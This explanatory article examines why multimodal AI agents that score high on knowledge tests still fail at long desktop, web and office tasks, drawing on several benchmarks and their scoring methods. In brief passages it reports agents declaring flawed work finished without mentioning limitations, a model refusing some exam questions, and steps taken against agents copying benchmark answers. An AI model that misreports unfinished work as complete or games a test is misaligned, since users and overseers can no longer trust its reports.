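# Why multimodal AI models that know a great deal still fail at multi-step tasks and exact tool use

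## Knowledge tests, agents and how an agent takes a step

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images as well as text, and sometimes audio or video. People can ask it a question, perhaps with a picture attached, and read the answer. They can also give it access to a browser, a desktop or a set of programs and ask it to complete a task. The model then works as an agent, meaning that software runs it in a loop in which it observes, chooses an action, sees the result and continues.

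A model can look much stronger on knowledge tests than as an agent. The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The results table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists scores of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so the 23-point gap has no meaning by itself. Still, few people who could pass the exam would expect to struggle with the office work.

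### What a knowledge test measures

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires naming the type of each stage in a drawing of a chemical reaction. About 14% of the questions need an image. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

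The organisers tested each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Some 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. In the January 2025 paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, at 8.0%. (OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4%, but only on the text questions, because it could not take in images.) Phan and colleagues point out that the low scores are partly by design, since the questions were selected because models got them wrong. The rise from 8% to 74.2% is real progress, but the initial score makes the models of early 2025 look less knowledgeable than they were.

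The model o1, at the start of that climb, answered from the question alone, while Fable 5.2, at the end, had tools. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* section in a web rendering of Anthropic's April 2026 model card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant that the model could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also work through up to three million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), condensing its notes as it went. A score under those conditions reflects both what the model retains from training and how well it searches, reads and calculates, so it is partly an agent score. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, so tools added about eight points and most of the score did not depend on them. That share may well differ for Fable 5.2.

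Phan and colleagues tried to keep out questions that a web search would settle. They compared models with and without search, manually reviewed the questions that search seemed to make answerable, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. But they used the search models of their time, and an agent that can open many pages and check its arithmetic in code can probably find answers that those models missed. An agent may also find answers in published discussions of the exam. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam, had a second model check every transcript for signs of a copied answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

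HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, gives a score closer to unaided knowledge. In October 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists the test as run without tools. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. So the leading models "know a great deal" in the sense that they can answer half or more of a list of very obscure questions, and they do even better on reasoning.

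In its runs of the original exam, Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 text questions, to keep models comparable, so its scores don't measure how well a model reads images. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, refusing 9% of the exam's questions and scoring 53%. A refusal under a safety policy doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. The answer key also has errors. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, which makes scores much above 80% on the original set hard to interpret.

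None of this affects the format's larger limit, which is that each question has one short answer and nothing the model does while working changes the question. Phan and colleagues said that even a high score would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

### The agent loop

In an agent task, every action changes the situation in which the model must choose the next one. The model produces text and cannot press a key or open a file directly. Software called the harness gives the model a screenshot or other observation, carries out the action specified in the model's text, and determines how much of the history the model sees in the next round.

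A request for an action is a tool call. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, a test of tool use with images, write it as a pair,

c = (tool(c), args(c)),

where the first item is the name of the tool and the second its arguments, meaning the exact inputs that the tool needs. A step contains one or more calls, and the steps in order make up the trajectory, the record of the whole run. In their set-up the model first reads the list of available tools and picks the ones it wants. It then writes its calls in a strict format. The harness runs them, adds the results to the conversation and keeps any image files in a workspace for later. After each step the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether it has enough evidence to finish. Other harnesses vary the details, but the cycle is much the same.

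Suppose a user asks an agent to find the October invoice from a firm named Harlow Print in a web mailbox and enter its total in a budget spreadsheet open in a second window. Before acting, the agent makes a plan: search the mailbox, open the invoice, read the total, enter it in the right cell, and save.

| Step | Observation | Tool call | Result | What the step mainly demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
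| 1 | Screenshot of the inbox | `click(x=412, y=88)` | The cursor is in the search box | Grounding |
| 2 | Inbox with the search box active | `type("Harlow Print October invoice", enter=true)` | Two messages: "Invoice 2207" and "Invoice 2207, corrected" | Argument-filling |
| 3 | The two search results | `click(x=530, y=214)` | The corrected message opens, with a PDF attached | Planning, then grounding |
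| 4 | The open message | `download(attachment=1)` | `invoice_2207b.pdf` is in the workspace | Argument-filling |
| 5 | Page 1 of the PDF | `crop(x=300, y=640, width=260, height=90)` | `total.png`, showing a subtotal of 1,180.00, tax of 236.00 and a total of 1,416.00 | Grounding |
| 6 | The spreadsheet, with months down the side and "Printing" above column D | `write_cell(cell="D11", value=1416.00)` | Cell D11 shows 1,416.00 | Argument-filling |
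| 7 | Screenshot of the changed spreadsheet | `save(file="budget.xlsx")` | The file is saved and the agent stops | Checking |

The downloaded PDF and the cropped picture are intermediate artifacts, meaning things the agent made or fetched along the way and then used again. The user didn't ask for them, but the figure in step 6 comes from the picture in step 5, which comes from the file in step 4. Zhou and colleagues call a trajectory multi-hop when a later call depends on an earlier one in this way. If the agent mistakes the subtotal for the total, the spreadsheet will be wrong even when every later step is correct.

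Grounding means linking a description or an intention to the right place on a screen or in an image. In step 1, the agent has to turn "the search box" into a pair of coordinates, and a model that knows the history of e-mail well may still click forty pixels too low. Zhou and colleagues regard grounding as the core difficulty of multimodal tool use, because the model has to interpret the image correctly before it can fill in any tool call.

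Filling in a tool's arguments is a separate demand from choosing the tool. By step 6 the agent may have chosen the right tool and read the right number, but it can still write the number to D10, which is September. Software does little to correct such mistakes. A human colleague told to "put it in the October row, D10" would probably notice the contradiction and ask, whereas the spreadsheet accepts the number.

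The agent checks its work throughout the loop, although the table marks checking only at the end. After each call, it can compare the new observation with what it expected. A click that misses the search box in step 1 does little harm if the agent notices that no cursor has appeared. If it types anyway, the text goes nowhere or into something else. The last check is deciding whether to stop, and an agent can get this wrong by declaring success with the file unsaved or by carrying on and spoiling finished work.

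Much of the argument about agents depends on the distinction between planning and execution. Planning is deciding what to do and in what order, including any changes the agent has to make during a run, such as choosing the corrected invoice after finding two. Execution is carrying out each part through exact calls. An agent that correctly copies the total from the original invoice has made a planning error, while one that picks the corrected invoice but mistypes its total as 1,461 has made an execution error. Both errors put a wrong number in the spreadsheet, so a reader has to check the trajectory to tell them apart.

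### How a run passes or fails

Suppose the invoice task has five requirements: the agent must use the corrected invoice, enter the full total, put it in the October row, leave every other cell alone and save the file. An agent that does everything except save the file scores 80% under partial scoring but zero under binary completion, which counts only tasks with every requirement met. If it misses one requirement in each of ten such tasks, its average scores are still 80% and zero.

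Both figures are valid. Partial scores better show how far an agent got, while binary completion is usually closer to what a user cares about, since a budget entry that the agent doesn't save is lost. But readers easily mistake one for the other. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 also lists 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of desktop work, but that is a partial score and doesn't mean the model finished nine tasks in ten.

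The checker, which may be a script, another model or a person, determines whether a requirement has been met. For the invoice, a script could open the saved file, read cell D11 and compare it with 1416. This check is quick to run and repeatable, but it covers only what its author thought to check. An agent that wiped the September row would pass unless the script also checked that row. An agent that entered the correct sum as text, with a currency sign in front, might fail. If the user never asked for a plain number, that failure would be a false negative, meaning a correct result marked as a failure.

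The tests in Artificial Analysis' index have different scoring rules. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, agents work by typing commands, and each run passes or fails a suite of automatic tests. In GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks about long documents, a model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer must satisfy all of them. The firm's version of AutomationBench gives credit for completed objectives, but none if the agent breaks a prohibition along the way.

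Grading even a short exam answer takes judgement. Phan and colleagues had o3-mini compare each response with the answer key. They told it to judge only whether the two matched, to accept small numerical differences and not to try solving the problem itself. They also warned their human reviewers that the exact matching used while collecting questions sometimes rejected correct answers. A checker can make far more mistakes when grading the outcome of a long agent task than when grading a single number or name.

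### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation for low agent scores is that the models lack abilities the tasks require. They may misjudge where a button is, lose track of a plan after thirty steps, or fail to notice that an action had no effect. Knowledge tests would reveal little of this because they don't require those abilities. If so, the low scores are a roughly accurate measure of the models' abilities, and better models are needed to raise them.

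The other explanation is that the tests and the software around the models (the harness) understate what the models can do. A checker may reject good work, or an instruction may leave out something the checker requires. The harness may shrink the screenshots, drop earlier results from the history or withhold a useful tool.

There is some evidence that the software around a model matters. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5 has a strict pass rate of 29.8% on GDP.pdf, which rises to 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. If the higher figures use the same strict scoring, most of the failures in the plain set-up came from the software and tools the model had. If they include partial credit, the comparison is much weaker evidence. When Artificial Analysis ran the test without tools in October 2026, the best model, Meta's Muse Wonder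 Full, scored only 33%.

A better harness can also hide a real weakness in the model. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models needed a complex helper harness to play Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game with vision alone. An older model with the helper might get as far in the game as the newer one without it, even though only the newer one could do so from the picture alone. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and separating their effects takes an experiment that changes one while holding the other fixed.

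Both explanations can be true of the same test. Suppose a checker passes 60 runs out of 100, and people who reread the 40 failures find that 10 of them were correct. The test understated the agent's success rate by ten percentage points, but the agent still failed 30 times. A checker can also pass bad work, so correcting a test may not raise the score. Both explanations can also apply to a single failure. If a harness shrinks the invoice until the digits blur and the agent reads 1,416 as 1,476, either a model with sharper vision or a full-size image would have prevented the error.

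## Tasks that start from an image or a web page

An end-to-end test gives an agent a task and some tools, then scores the final result. For the invoice task, that could mean checking only the saved spreadsheet. Most of the evidence that knowledgeable models fail at multi-step work comes from these tests, because they come closest to what a user sees.

### Questions about photographs

*AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 tasks that each begin with one or more real images, such as everyday photos, screenshots and technical diagrams. In one task, about a home renovation, the agent has to match a flooring style across several pictures, check that it has the right room, find the product's specifications online, and calculate the cost from the room's size and the way the flooring is packaged. The arithmetic is easy, but an agent that matches the wrong flooring at the start will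 look up the wrong product and get the wrong cost, even if it calculates correctly.

The agent has four tools, which let it search the web, search for images (with words or with a picture), open a web page, and run Python code, including code to crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image. It makes one call at a time and has at most 30 turns. Opening a page returns the page's main text, so the agent never has to click a button or fill in a form. The grounding problem is therefore to find the detail in the picture that decides the answer, rather than to hit a search box with the mouse. GPT-4.1 marks the final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key, which is usually a number or a short phrase.

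Su and colleagues started with more than 300,000 images. Claude Opus 4 discarded those with too little visual information and proposed a question for each of the others, and people chose 568 that could support a realistic task. Annotators rewrote the questions as a user might ask them and recorded the answers and the steps that led to them, which produced 315 tasks. The researchers ran these tasks with the tools. They used Gemini 3 Flash to check that each task needed at least two kinds of tool and dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without tools, which left 241. Two rounds of human checking cut these to 209. Each task took about four hours to make and takes an expert about 30 minutes to solve.

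AgentVista scores are low partly because the organisers chose hard material, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. AgentVista's model-based filter was milder, since it removed only questions a model could answer without tools, but the annotators also picked cases that depend on fine visual details. A low score on AgentVista therefore doesn't mean that agents fail at the same rate on ordinary photographs.

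Gemini 3 Pro solved the most tasks, 57 of 209 (27.3%). GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 51, and their gap with Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18.2%, and o4-mini came last with 6.2%. The leaderboard on the project's site, *AgentVista*, lists the same 14 models, all from 2025. These results are therefore about a year behind the frontier, and models such as Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2 Astra may do much better.

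Longer runs didn't bring higher scores. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 6.7 turns per task, while GPT-5.1 averaged 17.1 and scored 23.0%, and Grok-4 averaged 16.4 and scored 14.8%. GPT-4.1, which rarely made more than a couple of calls, got the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made about ten. The 30-turn limit probably had little effect on most tasks, although the hardest ones can take more than 25 turns.

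Su and colleagues also took tools away from two of the models:

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| Search and web pages only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Image processing only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro kept two-thirds of its score without any tools, even though the organisers had removed every task its predecessor could answer without them. So much of the score on this "tool use" test reflects what the model knows and can see unaided. Search accounted for nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's gain from tools, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only from image processing. Su and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Pro can see enough in the original image to search from it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to crop and enlarge the image first. The results fit this explanation, but Sonnet's entire gain was only nine tasks.

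A little over a quarter of the tasks come with more than one image. Of the 14 models, 13 did better on these tasks, even though the agent has to compare pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.8% on tasks with several images and 23.7% on tasks with one. Su and colleagues say the likely reason is that extra views settle ambiguities and show details that a single shot misses. They conclude that the main bottleneck is using tools over many steps and keeping track of constraints. But if extra views help for the reason they give, the agents lacked visual information on the single-image tasks, and seeing was a large part of the problem. The multi-image tasks may also be easier for some unrelated reason, since the comparison is between different tasks.

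### Where the image tasks went wrong

Su and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash read the failed trajectories of four models and label each trajectory with one reason it failed. The table shows each label's share of the failures for two of those models.

| Type of failure | Examples | GPT-5.2 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual misidentification | Misreading a label, confusing similar parts, miscounting | 42.3% | 42.1% |
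| Knowledge hallucination | Stating facts that neither the image nor the sources support | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| Calculation error | Wrong unit conversions, dates or sums | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| Tool execution failure | Invalid requests, empty results, pages that don't open | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| Instruction misinterpretation | Ignoring a time limit, answering a related question | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Other | Stopping early, contradictory answers | 10.9% | 8.2% |

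Misread images were also the largest category of failure for Gemini 3 Pro, at 39.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 59.6%. Failed tool calls account for only about a tenth of the failures in the table. This suggests that the models can usually write a valid call but put the wrong content into it because they have misread the image.

In one example, Gemini 3 Pro was given a photograph of a bookshop window with portraits of writers who support a campaign called Authors United. It had to work out which of the visible authors had a book on the *New York Times* bestseller list for the most weeks while the campaign was most active. The model found a local article about the window, but the article didn't list all the authors. It tried to extract names from the photo with code, then cropped the window into smaller pictures, but still couldn't tell who was in them. It made nine more tool calls. Reverse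 image searches on the crops didn't identify the authors, and the model ended up comparing the bestseller records of authors it had guessed. It answered Anthony Doerr, with about 84 weeks. The correct answer was Donna Tartt, whose novel *The Goldfinch* had 39 weeks.

In another run, the same model had to identify a university basketball arena. It cropped the logo on the floor, couldn't make it out, and ran three reverse image searches without a match. It then settled on the University of St. Thomas because the roof trusses and balcony track looked similar, and used its last calls to gather more pictures of that building, but the arena was UNC's. Su and colleagues found that agents can often zoom in on the right region but still fail because the image is blurry or the clue is faint. More planning would help in such cases only if it led the agent to admit that it had no reliable identification.

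The percentages are rough. Gemini 3 Flash, which assigned the labels, solved only 21% of the tasks itself, and a single label can't describe a run in which one mistake leads to another. Some of the published examples could go in a different category. In a jigsaw task, Gemini 3 Pro wrote code to separate the pieces, but it merged neighbouring ones and found 24 instead of 35. This was labelled "tool execution failure", but the tool ran the code as written and the method was at fault. In another task, a user asks about a hard white lump on the roots of a plant that had been overwatered. The model decided it was a nursery plug covered in dried fungus, but it was residue from healed root rot. This was labelled "knowledge hallucination", though "visual misidentification" would fit about as well.

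Grading only the final answers would give zero for the bookshop, arena, jigsaw and plant tasks alike. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model misread the picture, searched badly or miscalculated. Comparing scores across models or sets of tools can narrow down the reasons, as the table of tool removals does.

Correct answers can also mislead. In one task, the model sees a pair of Dior sneakers and must say whether they are real, giving at least two visual reasons. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered that they were fake. In the record on the *AgentVista* site, its final argument relies mainly on a sticker inside the shoe with the code A8513. The answer key doesn't mention the sticker, and the model's searches for the code had found no match. Su and colleagues' shorter account of the run adds a reason that is in the key, the font and stitching on the tongue, so marking the answer correct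 may be fair. But a guess has a 50% chance of being right, and a checker that looks mainly at the verdict can't tell whether the model guessed or examined the shoes.

Su and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash 16 times on every task. At least one of the 16 answers was correct on 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 21.1% for a single attempt. The model could therefore sometimes solve many of the tasks it usually failed, although lucky guesses account for some of the difference. When the model had to choose the best of its 16 answers, it reached only 30.6%, so it often failed to pick a correct answer that it had already produced.

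Models also struggle with shorter tasks. On the 828 visual agent tasks in *Agent-X* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), even the best models completed the full chain of steps less than half of the time. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5 needs an average of 3.4 tool-calling turns per Agent-X task, against 12.7 on AgentVista. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because Agent-X scores also depend on the intermediate steps.

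### Long errands on live websites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) argued that web agents' impressive earlier scores were too generous. It introduced Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites in which a model reads the record of a whole run and passes or fails it. The older tests have since become too easy to tell good agents apart. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular websites, including searches, forms and travel look-ups, and a system built on Claude Fable 5 leads it with 99.19%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. The same site lists GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra as the top scorer, with 92.2%, on BrowseComp, whose short-answer questions require persistent searching. Finding facts on the web, even well-hidden ones, is no longer the best agents' main weakness.

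Models score lower on longer tasks. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks in *Odysseys* that each run across several websites. They built 90 from the browsing histories of 248 people by joining related pieces of browsing into longer requests. They wrote another 30 and had a model draft the last 80 for people to review. An easy task is to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a shop has a certain pot in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher part. A hard one is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a real game date for each, travel between them, places to stay and local food, and compile it all in an online document.

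Each task has about six requirements, and a judge model uses the screenshots and actions to check each one separately. In April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average and met all of them in 44.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 31.0%. Opus 4.6 took about 81 steps per task, so even a successful run gave it many chances to lose track of a request. Opus 4.6 is several releases behind the current Claude models, so its 44.5% is best read as a spring 2026 figure.

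Jang and colleagues also scored the runs with the judge from Online-Mind2Web, which gave Opus 4.6 only 37.0%. To check both methods, they had people label 120 of Opus 4.6's runs. Of the runs that people considered fully successful, the Online-Mind2Web judge passed about 70% and the requirement-by-requirement method passed 97%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.51 for the Online-Mind2Web judge and 0.85 for the requirement-by-requirement method. The Online-Mind2Web judge, which came out of a study of inflated scores, was therefore too strict with a strong agent on long tasks. It was more lenient than the other method with a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-9B, passing 18.0% of tasks against 13.5%, but the human labels don't cover that model, so it's unclear which figure is more accurate.

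Other web results are harder to explain by length alone. Neurohive's *ClawBench* summarises a test of everyday online tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 led seven models with 33.3% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. On two tests in controlled environments, OSWorld for desktop work and WebArena for websites, Sonnet 4.6 scores between 72.5% and 75% and GPT-5.4 between 67% and 72.5%. Neurohive takes the drop as a sign of how much more demanding the real web is, which may explain why both models fell but not why GPT-5.4 fell so much further. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on Odysseys, which also uses the live web. This suggests that something particular to ClawBench affected GPT-5.4, perhaps the choice of tasks, the harness or the way the test judges a run.

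TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* describes a September 2026 study in which Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, rated 45 agents on ten capabilities, with up to two points for each. Claude for Chrome came first with 18 out of 20, and OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome scored 14. Agents scored lowest on completing transactions, averaging 0.43 out of two. They often reached the checkout but couldn't make the purchase.

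The headline's phrase "despite claiming they can" refers to claims made by the companies that build the agents. According to IT Brief UK, Decodo first scored how clearly each company documented a function in public material such as pricing pages and changelogs, then tested selected claims in real workflows. An agent could therefore lose points because its maker had written a vague product page. The checkout result is also ambiguous, because a company may deliberately stop its agent from spending a user's money. More than half of the agents that could handle multi-step workflows had no documented safeguard before irreversible actions.

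### Web research that ends in a file

Much office work involves finding information and then making something with it. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, tested agents on this with KNOWS, a set of 110 browser tasks that end in a Google document, slide deck or spreadsheet. A typical task is to make a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds. The title slide needs large, bold, dark-orange text, the presenter's name and a background image with a credit. Five more slides each need a bold-italic heading, bullet points from a reliable source, a citation in the lower left, and a picture on the right with its own credit. The last slide is a summary. A task like this takes people two to three hours.

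Gill and colleagues divide each task into about six checkpoints, such as the title slide, and each checkpoint into several checks, for an average of about 25 checks per task. The share of checks passed is a partial score, and full success is binary completion. A third measure, stricter than the first, counts a checkpoint only if the agent passed every check in it. The September 2026 results differ enormously depending on which of these measures one reads:

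| System | Full success | Checkpoints completed | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser | 2.7% | 35.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in an open-source harness | 0% | 21.8% | 46.7% |
| ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser | 0% | 21.6% | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the open-source harness | 0% | 16.7% | 39.1% |

The 2.7% amounts to three tasks, all text documents. No system produced a fully correct spreadsheet or slide deck. The partial scores are higher, but they can make a bad result look better than it is. Comet passed 59% of the checks on one slide deck that Gill and colleagues describe as a visual mess, with only about one checkpoint in seven complete.

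Comet did best on checks that need an exact match, such as a name or a formatting setting, passing 83% of them. It passed about 65% of the checks on position and overlap, and 61% of those on the structure of the file. Much of the shortfall on structure came from one group of similar tasks, in which the decks lacked the requested slides. Comet also passed only about two-thirds of the checks on information retrieval. The study's title is therefore a little too neat, since Comet had difficulty getting all the facts right as well as making the file.

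The 2.7% may understate what the agents did. Some of the checks need a record of the pages an agent visited, which Comet doesn't provide. Gill and colleagues attribute 114 of Comet's 939 failed checks to this missing record, 104 of them in spreadsheet tasks. If the headline score also counts these as failures, the affected spreadsheets couldn't have achieved full success however good they were. An expert who reviewed 100 of the automatic verdicts agreed with only 82. The disagreements may run in both directions, but full success is very sensitive to false negatives because a file has to pass every check. If the checks wrongly rejected just 3% of correct items, a flawless file with 25 checks would pass less than half of the time, since 0.97²⁵ is about 0.47.

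However, the people who built the tasks made a correct file for each, and those files passed every check. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it is weaker evidence that the checks accept other correct solutions, because the researchers had debugged the checks on those same files. They also didn't test a separate group of people, so we don't know how often a competent person fails on a small formatting request. Even a generous correction for these problems would leave a large gap, since Comet failed a third of the checks that didn't depend on its browsing record.

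The gap looks very different in a newer test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026). GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes, without access to the text inside the documents. A fixed program then checked the saved files item by item. Several models, including Opus 5.5 and Terra, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

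Some of the gap between 2.7% and 98% comes from scoring, since the 98% gives partial credit and its closest equivalent in KNOWS is Comet's 64.7%. The models behind the 98% are also newer, and their tasks are easier. They receive the input files and a short brief, while an agent in KNOWS has to find its own material on the web and decide how to arrange it. Microsoft's software probably doesn't explain the gap, because when Gill and colleagues had Comet repeat five of their tasks in Microsoft's web programs, it did better on two and worse on two. Together, the two tests suggest that leading agents can now operate an office program in a browser almost perfectly, but they don't show whether the same agents would complete the longer KNOWS tasks.

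Misreading still causes errors even at scores of 98%. In the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely, reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. Opus 5.5 lost points only on two tasks in which the agent had to follow a drawn line. The main finding from AgentVista was similar, with misread images accounting for some 40% to 60% of failures, but most runs in that test failed. Here, misreading accounts for most of a loss of about 2%.

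The agents also rarely noticed these losses. Each agent was instructed to finish once it believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. This needn't involve an attempt to deceive, since an agent that has misread a figure usually has no reason to doubt its reading. But a user who reads only the closing message would assume those 349 files were finished work.

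## Hour-long workflows on a desktop computer

Agents have improved on short desktop tasks much as they have on short office tasks in a browser. OSWorld, a test from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives an agent a real desktop and a small job that takes a person about two minutes and rarely involves more than one or two programs. In the first results on the project page (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld*), people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores between 78.7% and 85.4% for leading models on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version that XLANG Lab issued after collecting about 300 reported issues with the original.

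In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the corrected version of the earlier test, but argue that such scores overstate progress because the tasks are too short and narrow. Their successor test has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They built 31 websites that imitate real services, such as e-mail, banking and team chat, and added desktop programs for office work, video editing, engineering and science. In some tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. In others, the agent has to notice that something is missing and ask a simulated user, a second model with limited knowledge of the task.

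Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The checker examines only the final state of the files and websites, so an agent can use any method to get there. Scripts determine most of the score, and a model judges the remaining 11.5% or so, which includes questions such as whether an e-mail suits its purpose.

The 1.6 hours is a rough figure because the researchers combined the midpoints of time ranges, such as 10 to 30 minutes, that two annotators gave for each task. Two annotators also completed every task, which shows that the tasks are possible. But they were checking the scoring rules as they went, so we can't infer from their success how often an ordinary office worker would satisfy all 27 checkpoints.

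### The June 2026 results

The agents saw screenshots and had up to 500 steps per task. In some runs they could batch their tool calls, sending several clicks or keystrokes before seeing the next screenshot. Yuan and colleagues ran each model in the table at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Calls per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
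| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 259,500 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 150,500 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 185,900 | $22.30 |

The best agent completed about 22 of the 108 tasks. GPT-5.5 had almost the same partial score as Opus 4.7 but completed 14 tasks, while Opus 4.7 with batching completed about 20. MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus each completed between 2.8% and 4.6% of the tasks.

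With batching, Opus 4.8 went from 190 calls in 190 steps to 482 calls in 103 steps, but its cost hardly fell and it completed only about two more tasks. Opus 4.7 completed four or five more tasks, with no change in its partial score. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Higher completion rates required increasingly more output tokens per percentage point. GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% binary completion using about 2,900 output tokens per point. Opus 4.7 reached 18.2%, using roughly 22,000 more tokens for each additional point, and Opus 4.8's further gain took about 31,000 per point. Yuan and colleagues conclude that closing the rest of the gap will take disproportionately more computation. But these figures come from three different models from two companies, so they don't show what one model would achieve by thinking for longer.

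The same June runs provide a little evidence on that question. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (Snorkel AI is a research partner of the benchmark), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 33.9% on partial credit at medium effort and 41.5% at maximum effort, but its binary completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. More steps helped some agents and not others. With one call per step, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks within 150 steps, 13% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at 13% throughout because it usually stopped on its own after about 95 steps.

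### Long tasks and easy tasks

GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Both completed 16.7% of the tasks that take 90 to 137 minutes, about 5% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 also completed none of the longest tasks. The analysis by length does not include Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the June results.

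The longest group has only 17 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 17 about 42% of the time, so the 0% result is hard to tell apart from a low but nonzero success rate. The drop from about 17% is more convincing because it appears in the last two groups and in both of the better models. But length can't be the whole explanation, since these models also failed at least three-quarters of the shortest tasks.

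On software tasks, the evaluator METR has found that an agent's success depends mainly on how long the work takes a person. Yuan and colleagues found a weaker connection for desktop tasks. They called a task easy for people if it took them less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five models' partial scores averaged above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, 11.1% were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning the average was below 30%.

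The finding is weaker than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a group of just nine tasks, one of which was easy for agents. The five models also include two weaker ones, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, whose partial scores on the whole test were only about 22%. If the other three scored 90% on a task and these two scored 30%, the average would be 66% and the task wouldn't count as easy. Still, some of these tasks are hard for agents for reasons unrelated to length, such as having to close a window that keeps moving.

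### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In one run that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. According to the instruction, the receipts are in the mailbox, the charges are in the bank account and other material is on the desktop. The employer's reimbursement guide is already open, and the agent can take the user's personal details from an earlier claim.

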